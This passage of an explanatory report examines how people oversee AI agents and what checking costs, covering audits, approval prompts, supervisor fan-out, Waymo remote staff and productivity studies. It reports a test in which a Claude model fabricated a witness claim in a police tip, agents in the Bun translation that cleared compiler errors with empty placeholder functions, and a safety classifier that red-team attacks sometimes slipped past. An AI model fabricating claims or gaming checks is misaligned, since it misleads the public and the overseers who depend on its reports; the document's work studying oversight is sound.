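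The firm can keep auditing a few reports to catch such changes, but this is slow. Suppose it spends two and a half hours a week auditing five of its 100 weekly reports, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. The auditor will need four weeks on average to find the first flawed report, and by then the agent will have written about 20 flawed reports.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

Random samples work well for estimating how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but poorly for finding rare and serious ones. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

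Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the test. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

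Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip probably did little harm, because the police system had flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

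The logs contained the evidence from the first day, but reading logs takes time. A random sample would probably have missed it. If an agent does something like this in one run out of 10,000, a person who reads 300 random runs has a 3% chance of seeing it. Reading every run in which the agent submitted a form would be much more efficient, but the developer would first have to realise that forms are risky, and the instructions suggest that nobody had.

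Even a perfect search of the logs would have found the tip only after the police received it. If an action can't be undone, somebody or something has to check it beforehand.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command or editing a file. Users could instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they saw a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used these options.

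People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people moving from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

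The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. An agent that asks at the right moment saves its user from watching for that moment, but Anthropic notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones.

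Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. The agent took about ten actions for each message from a user, about five for novices and 12 for experts. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

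None of these figures measures how good the oversight was. A user who reads every command and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves everything without looking. Experienced users might interrupt more often because they notice more problems, or just because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. To measure the quality of oversight, a researcher has to know which actions were dangerous and count how many of those actions users stopped.

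### Fading vigilance

Psychologists had reason to expect that people would stop reading the approval requests. Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, a job they do badly. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also lose their skills without practice, although the failures that the machine cannot handle tend to need the most skill. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

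*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. The 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code on a practice project, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

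The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, so the figure for ordinary users may be higher. The decline within sessions may also be partly due to comparing different people, because testers who click quickly get through more requests. But ordinary users approve 97% of requests, which is consistent with many of them not reading the requests. If reading a request takes ten seconds and a bad command sets the user back ten hours, reading saves time only if more than one request in 3,600 is dangerous.

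Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking them to approve those as well would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026.

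This is a company's study of its own product, and approving the default requests was a low standard to beat. The classifier also missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to pay more attention when there is less to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, not necessarily because it is dangerous. But a plan gives them one substantial decision, whereas approving every action could mean dozens of small ones. If an agent writes market reports, a firm might do better to have the analyst approve the list of sources and the forecasting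 method rather than every search.

### How many agents one person can supervise

An agent that needs little attention leaves its supervisor free to run others. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University studied how many robots one person could control, which they called fan-out. If an agent can work unattended for $U$ minutes and then needs $A$ minutes of attention, the simplest estimate is

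$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{U + A}{A}.$$

If an agent works alone for 40 minutes and then needs ten minutes of help, each cycle takes 50 minutes, so one person can supervise $50/10 = 5$ agents. The person helps each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

In real work, people who switch between agents also have to recall what each one was doing. If that takes five minutes, each visit lasts 15 minutes instead of 10, and the fan-out falls to about 3.7 agents.

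Agents also have to wait when several need help at once. Suppose the times vary at random around the same averages of 40 and ten minutes (with exponential distributions, the usual assumption in queueing theory). With five agents, each waits an average of 12 minutes each time it needs help, even though the supervisor is idle for 20% of the day. The five agents get as much done as four would if they never had to wait. Adding three more agents increases output by only about 21% and lengthens the average wait to over half an hour.

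The formula also shows that when agents get faster, one person may be able to supervise fewer of them at once. If an analyst spends 25 minutes specifying and checking a market report that an agent writes in five minutes, the fan-out is only 1.2. If a new model writes the report in 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to 1.02. One analyst can handle at most 2.4 reports an hour, however many agents the firm runs.

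Longer tasks give a supervisor more time for other agents. In Anthropic's February study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, barely enough time to look at anything else. But the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The results of longer turns may also take longer to check, so one person can't necessarily supervise more agents.

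### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are one of the few cases where a company has published how many people supervise a large number of agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides over 400,000 rides in that time. That is at most 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

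Olsen's formula does not apply directly to Waymo's 43 vehicles per person. It would imply that each car could drive unattended for 42 times as long as it needed help, but some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging, and the staff need spare time to answer quickly. The formula also assumes that an agent stops until somebody helps it, whereas a Waymo car usually carries on. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve a vast majority of their requests before a person answers. When somebody does answer, helping the car usually takes only seconds.

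For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to disclose it. Staffing ratios alone are weak evidence of how much help the cars need, because they also depend on regulation. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule.

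Waymo's staff share a single pool of requests, so a car doesn't have to wait for a particular person who is busy with another car. This works well as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars needed help at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. The company then paused its service.

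A backlog can grow quickly. If 70 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last waits about seven minutes, long enough to block a junction. Some of the stranded cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

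Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety (not the Koopman of search theory), called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo mainly sought to reduce the number of requests. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help.

The speed of the answers is a poor measure of their quality. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Companies therefore have to check the remote workers as well as the cars. In a letter published with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Tesla describes auditing random help requests and taking operators off duty for coaching if they need it.

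### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used about 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner describes being the only engineer supervising the agents (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, an optimistic speed for careful review, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner read many of them next to the original, but most of the checking had to be done by other means.

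Bun's existing tests made more than a million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the agents could run them unchanged on the Rust version. The Rust compiler also rejected many mistakes, and at one point the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. At least two other Claude agents reviewed each change. They saw the new code but none of the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to find out why it was wrong. One reviewer found code that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same memory twice.

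Sumner spent most of the time on the process that produced the code. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. During the translation, Sumner read samples of the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For example, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. One such instruction can improve thousands of later changes, far more than fixing a single file by hand.

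By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig version also updated a list of files. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the version it builds for users, so the update ran only in the version for developers. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line could easily miss this.

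Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Anthropic's model that was not yet public. But the result is in wide use. Claude Code has run on the translated Bun since June, and Willison (2026), an outside developer, found evidence of this in an installed copy. Since the translation, the team has tested parts of Bun with 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes that Claude wrote and people reviewed.

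One person could supervise so many agents largely because other people had already decided what Bun should do. Those decisions were recorded in the old code, which the agents could copy, and in tests built up over years. An agent writing a new program or a forecast of aluminium prices has no earlier version to match, so its supervisor has to make many more of these decisions during the work.

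## What studies of AI-assisted work have measured

The translation of Bun took one engineer 11 days, but nobody knows how long the same engineer would have needed without AI. To measure how much time AI saves, researchers have to compare work done with and without it. Randomised trials give the most reliable comparison, because they assign AI at random to people or tasks. Company records cover far more work, but people who take up AI may differ from those who don't. Surveys are the least reliable, because they rely on people to judge their own speed.

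To learn whether checking uses up the time AI saves, researchers also have to measure how long people spend checking and how many errors they miss. Few studies have measured either.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known trial took place in early 2025, with much weaker AI models than today's. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The tasks were real bug fixes and improvements to open-source projects the programmers already worked on. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

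Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they still thought AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The researchers also measured part of the checking time by labelling each activity in recordings of the programmers' screens, to within about ten seconds. On the 44 tasks with AI that had usable recordings, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it.

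If those shares held for every task, work that took 100 minutes by hand would take 119 minutes with AI, including about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without any review it would still take 108 minutes, so review alone does not explain the slowdown. But 11 minutes is probably too low for all checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and programmers often tested AI code before deciding whether to keep it.

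Much of that effort went into code the programmers never used. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and solving it by hand. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI code, and all the programmers said they had to modify it.

The trial did not measure escaped errors. The closest measure is the time programmers spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their work, which reflects only the problems the colleague found. Lijo calculated from METR's published data that these corrections took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance.

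The setting was difficult for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They knew many things nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay. AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best, and not at all on those where they had expected it to save the most time. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later models.

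### What the same data can and cannot show

Lijo reproduced the trial's 19% slowdown, which is based on the average logarithm of task times and so describes the effect on a typical task. Comparing average hours with and without AI in the same data gives a slowdown of 24%. The figures differ mainly because task times varied more with AI, and very long tasks affect average hours more than they affect an average of logarithms. The 24% figure matters more to an employer who pays by the hour.

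Neither figure is precise, because the trial had only 16 programmers. Using a method designed for small samples, Lijo found that the interval around the 19% figure just included zero. Reliably detecting a 10% change in task time would take about 1,350 tasks, more than five times as many as the trial had.

It is even less clear how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. Suppose three tasks take one, two and three hours by hand, and three similar tasks take 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2 hours with AI. AI might add 12 minutes to every task, or it might cut the two-hour task to 1.2 hours and the three-hour task to 2.2 while stretching the one-hour task to 3.2. The average times are the same in both cases, but AI saves time on none of the tasks in the first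 and on two of the three in the second.

A worker who could tell in advance which tasks AI would speed up could use it only for those. The trial found that these programmers lost time on average, but it didn't measure how much time they could have saved by choosing better when to use AI.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up by then, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much.

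The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose five tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on four of them and 80% on the fifth. The overall saving is 20%, but if programmers always hold back the fifth task, the measured saving will be only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers more selective.

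Agents also made time harder to record, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran and then could not say how long each task had taken. Such a trial would also have trouble measuring time spent checking the agents' work, since a person may review one agent's work while waiting for another to finish.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by an outside analyst, combined the two groups and found a time saving of 6%. On tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the saving was 12%. The analyst tried several cut-offs and preferred one that gave a large difference, so the 12% may be too high. The analyst also made a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and programmers, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, which raised the overall saving to 20%.

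METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes "material acceleration" to the newer models. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on what programmers told METR and on the tasks missing from the trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, avoids some of these problems by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

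If the newer model left part of the work, such as checking, unchanged, that part took at most 4.4 of the eight hours. This limit may not apply to other work, because participants in the pilot could measure a program's speed just by running it. The pilot had no group that worked without AI, so it measured the difference between two models, not the total time AI saves.

### Trials that measured the quality of the work

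In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, 2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues measured errors as well as time in an experiment with management consultants. They gave some consultants GPT-4, and gave some of that group an overview of how to write instructions for it. They chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly.

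The results in the first two columns of figures below come from Lijo. The last column is the average time divided by the share of correct answers.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | 44.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 43.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 with an overview | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 43.7 minutes |

The consultants with GPT-4 were 18% to 30% faster but, on average, 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The time per correct answer was almost the same in every group. Even if a client could spot and discard wrong answers instantly and without effort, GPT-4 would have saved only about 2% of the time.

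Wrong answers usually do cost something. The consultants who received the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. AI therefore saved time overall only if dealing with a wrong answer took less than

$$\frac{11.5}{0.245} \approx 47\ \text{minutes}.$$

A client who acted on bad advice would probably lose much more than that.

On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 took 25% less time, and their work scored at least 30% higher. The danger was that they could not easily tell which tasks suited it. They may have trusted the model too much, as the theory of over-trust predicts, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment does them no harm. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations. The experiment measured errors but did not separately measure the time consultants spent checking.

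In a trial with physicians, by contrast, AI improved the work but made it slower. According to Lijo's summary, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians with AI scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning and took 119 seconds longer per case. Some of that extra time presumably went to reading the AI's answers and deciding whether to believe them, but the total time per case does not show how much.

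AI clearly saved time when the result was easy to check. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it and were about as likely to succeed. As Becker and colleagues point out, the programmers could see the automatic tests that their code had to pass. The tests run in seconds, whereas the participants in Becker's study had to satisfy colleagues with high standards.

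Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people with access to AI completed writing tasks in 40% less time and received grades 18% higher. Graders can assess how well a short text reads without being affected by its mistakes, so the result may not apply to documents in which every figure must be right.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine what happened to checking when AI increased output across a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The researchers analysed about 196,000 changes by 802 programmers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

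The company reached its goal after ten months. Active programmers made an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared programmers before and after they began using AI with others at the company in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each programmer's own use of AI. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because that part reached everyone at the same time. The changes did not get smaller, which they would have if programmers had split up their work to meet the target.

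The company had also grown, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. There were therefore about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

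These percentages don't show how much unreviewed code there was, because the total was growing fast. The table applies them to every 100 changes the company made in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. As with approvals in Claude Code, the records do not show how carefully people read the changes they approved without comment.

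Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same programmer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the delay came from overloaded reviewers. The measure is elapsed time, which includes the hours a change spends waiting in a queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

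The drop in human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people would have found, or the earlier human reviews may have caught few errors. But most faults never lead anyone to reverse a change, and some take years to appear. He et al. had no record of defects or service failures, so they could not directly measure the errors that reviewers missed.

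The company avoided a long queue by accepting less human checking rather than by making it faster. Its computing costs were still modest compared with the cost of its engineers' time. Spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold to $856 per programmer per month, or about $19 for each change. At $100 an hour, $19 pays for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Evidence from many companies

The same pattern appears in a much larger set of companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review.

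The number of tasks these firms finished did not clearly rise, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become larger. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The researchers conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

This is the strongest evidence that checking reduces the benefit of coding agents, because it covers many firms and tracks the work to completion. It isn't proof, since firms that adopted agents early may have differed in other ways, and some of the extra code may have been of little use even if reviewed quickly. The review times are again elapsed time, not the hours people worked on each review.

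In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. The researchers combined data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. Once programmers had adopted autonomous agents, AI had increased the number of code updates they saved by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to work that people still have to do in the later stages. That work includes deciding what to build and when to release it as well as reviewing code, so the study doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to review.

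Data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams' work, come closest to measuring both how much checking people do and how often it fails. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Faros data, published in May 2026, from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers' output kept rising with AI, but review time, bugs per programmer and service incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

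If AI caused these trends, it led the teams to spend longer on review and still let more errors through. But the data show only that the trends occurred together. Teams may have become better at recording bugs or taken on riskier projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that programmers reversed stayed flat, so the rise in errors may not be universal.

### How much work appears in a day

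Epoch AI studied 41 engineers who regularly contribute to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make each change, then added up the estimates for each engineer's working days. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, compared with 2% a year earlier and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

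No engineer can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so days above that limit suggest that AI was saving time. The amount saved is uncertain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had to guess how engineers spread work on longer changes over several days. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would not have tried to build everything they built with it.

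The analysis did not measure the time spent checking work or the errors that reviewers missed. The models were instructed to exclude delays caused by code review and to count every accepted change as a success. If reviewers approved changes too quickly, the engineers would appear more productive.

### What workers report about themselves

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made respondents' work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

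The gap between gains in speed and gains in value is reasonable, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. A researcher might never spend two days building an interactive chart that adds little to the research, but might build it if AI cuts the time to an hour. Respondents who counted such tasks would report a large increase in speed even if their most important work went no faster.

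METR has several reasons to think that some of the answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part. METR ran the survey itself and paid about 70% of the respondents.

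The survey asked how people review AI work, but METR did not analyse those answers, and the published results contain no estimate of checking time or errors. Workers' own estimates of how many hours they spend checking would be easy to collect but hard to trust. In the 2025 trial, programmers misjudged AI's effect on their total time by about 40 percentage points, and most people have a poorer sense of how long they spend on one part of a task than on the whole.

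### Where checking cancelled the gain

None of these studies shows that checking alone cancelled the time AI saved. Becker and colleagues' trial comes closest, but its programmers also lost time writing instructions, waiting, and making attempts they later abandoned. Among the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, slower review probably cancelled much, and perhaps all, of the gain in code output. The consultants still worked faster but made more mistakes. The company that doubled its output kept its gain by having people review a smaller share of the code.

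| Study | Checking time | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Partly, from screen recordings | No |
| METR, late-2025 trial | No | No |
| Consultants with GPT-4 | No | Yes, as wrong answers |
| Physicians with AI | No | Partly, as reasoning scores |
| He and colleagues | Only elapsed time | Only reversals and later fixes |
| Chen and Stratton | Only elapsed time | No |
| Faros data in *Vibe Coding* | Review time | Bugs and incidents, without a control group |
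| Epoch AI | No | No |
| METR, worker survey | No | No |

No randomised trial in the table measured both the time people spent checking and the errors that remained. Lijo recommends that independent auditors examine finished work from both groups without knowing which group used AI. Lijo also recommends that researchers record checking time separately where they can.

Such a trial would need a lot of human judgement. Suppose AI raises the share of market reports with a serious error from 5% to 8%. Auditors would need to examine about 1,060 reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 30 minutes per report, auditing all 2,120 would take about 1,060 hours and cost about $106,000 at $100 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the reports.

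## Whether human checking limits the wider economy

A company that runs short of reviewers can hire some from its rivals, but a whole economy has to train new ones, and people take years to gain the experience that judging difficult work requires. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this shortage will become the main limit on growth as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In the paper's theory, doing the work gets ever cheaper while checking it stays expensive, so firms use work that nobody has checked.

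### The costs of doing and checking a task

Catalini and colleagues give each task $i$ two costs. The cost to automate it is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})},$$

where $H_i$ is the task's complexity, $K_C$ is the stock of computing, $A$ is public knowledge, and $K_{IP}$ is private knowledge such as a firm's records and training data. Doubling the amount of computing halves the cost of automating every task. The cost to verify the result is

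$$c_H(i) = w(S_{nm})\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}},$$

where $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience, $w$ is the wage that such experience earns, and $t_{fb}$ is the time it takes for the true outcome to show. That time is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for an investment in a new company.

Experience makes checking quicker because an expert can often foresee an outcome, but it can make each check more expensive. If wages grow with experience $S_{nm}$ as $S_{nm}^{1.5}$, a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41% more.

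The time in the second formula is how long somebody remains responsible for a mistake that has not yet been discovered, not how long a person spends reading. A ten-minute review of a ten-year investment therefore counts as very expensive.

A firm automates a task if $c_A$ is below the wage $w$, and pays for checking if $c_H$ is below its verification budget $B$, the most it will spend on it. The verifiable share, $s_v$, is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions.

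In the following example, a market-research firm has three tasks. The wage is $100 per task, the budget is $50, the checker's experience is 10, and computing multiplied by knowledge is also 10.

| Task | Complexity | Cost to automate | Days until the outcome shows | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a table of prices | 200 | $20 | 1 | $10 |
| Forecast next quarter's price | 500 | $50 | 90 | $900 |
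| Inspect a smelter in person | 5,000 | $500 | 3 | $30 |

Only the price table is both cheap to automate and affordable to check, so $s_v$ is one third. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the safe industrial zone. The forecast is in the runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap but checking costs too much. The smelter inspection is in the human artisan zone, where a person still does the work and checking is affordable. The fourth zone, pure tacit work, covers tasks that are too expensive both to automate and to check, such as deciding which markets the firm should enter over the next decade.

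Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks cheap to automate minus the share affordable to check. In the example both shares are two thirds, so the gap is zero, even though the firm has good reason to use forecasts that nobody checks. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. The share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, here one third, is a better measure.

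If computing grows tenfold, automating the three tasks costs $2, $5 and $50, and a robot takes over the smelter inspection. The measurability gap rises to one third. Checking the forecast still costs $900, because more computing doesn't shorten the wait to find out the price of aluminium.

### Why firms would use unchecked work

One might expect a firm to stop automating when it cannot afford to check the results. But the agent's forecast costs $50 less than an analyst's, and a competitor that uses such forecasts can charge clients less. The firm has a reason to hold back only if it expects to pay for the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues assume that it chooses its budget $B$ to minimise

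$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a,$$

where $C(B)$ is spending on checking, $L_a$ is the amount of work agents do, and $\tau$ is alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intended. The term $\ell$ is how much the firm has to pay for failures, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. When $\ell$ is close to zero, the cheapest policy is to check almost nothing. Workers who do not pay for their own mistakes face a similar incentive, but here the firm passes the loss on to its clients or the public.

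Catalini and colleagues call the misaligned part of the unchecked work, $(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$, a "Trojan Horse" externality. It looks like good work and uses real resources, but fails later. Their examples include software with a hidden vulnerability and an AI tutor that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. They expect a "Hollow Economy" if such work grows faster than people's ability to check it, with measured output rising sharply while much of it is worthless.

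In an interview with MIT Sloan, Catalini said that limiting AI to assisting people is unlikely to survive competitive pressure. Catalini instead recommends that firms build monitoring into how they use AI and bring people back in when needed.

### The future supply of checkers

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. Catalini and colleagues describe how the stock of experience changes over time as

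$$\dot S_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm},$$

where $T_m$ is the share of people's time that goes into routine work, $T_{sim}$ is the share that goes into deliberate practice, such as simulations, and $d$ is the rate at which experience is lost. In the long run the stock settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$.

When 40% of time goes to routine work and 10% to practice, and 5% of the stock is lost each year, the stock is 10, as in the example. If automation cuts routine work to 10%, the stock eventually falls to 4. Checking then costs 2.5 times as much at the same wage, so the smelter inspection rises from $30 to $75, which is over the firm's budget. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. At these rates, the stock takes 14 years to fall halfway to its new level.

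Experts may also help to automate their own work, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. One example is the professionals who write marking criteria for AI companies. Each correction or review comment can become training data, which adds to $K_{IP}$ and lowers the cost of automation. An expert who refuses to supply this data gains little, because another will probably accept the job.

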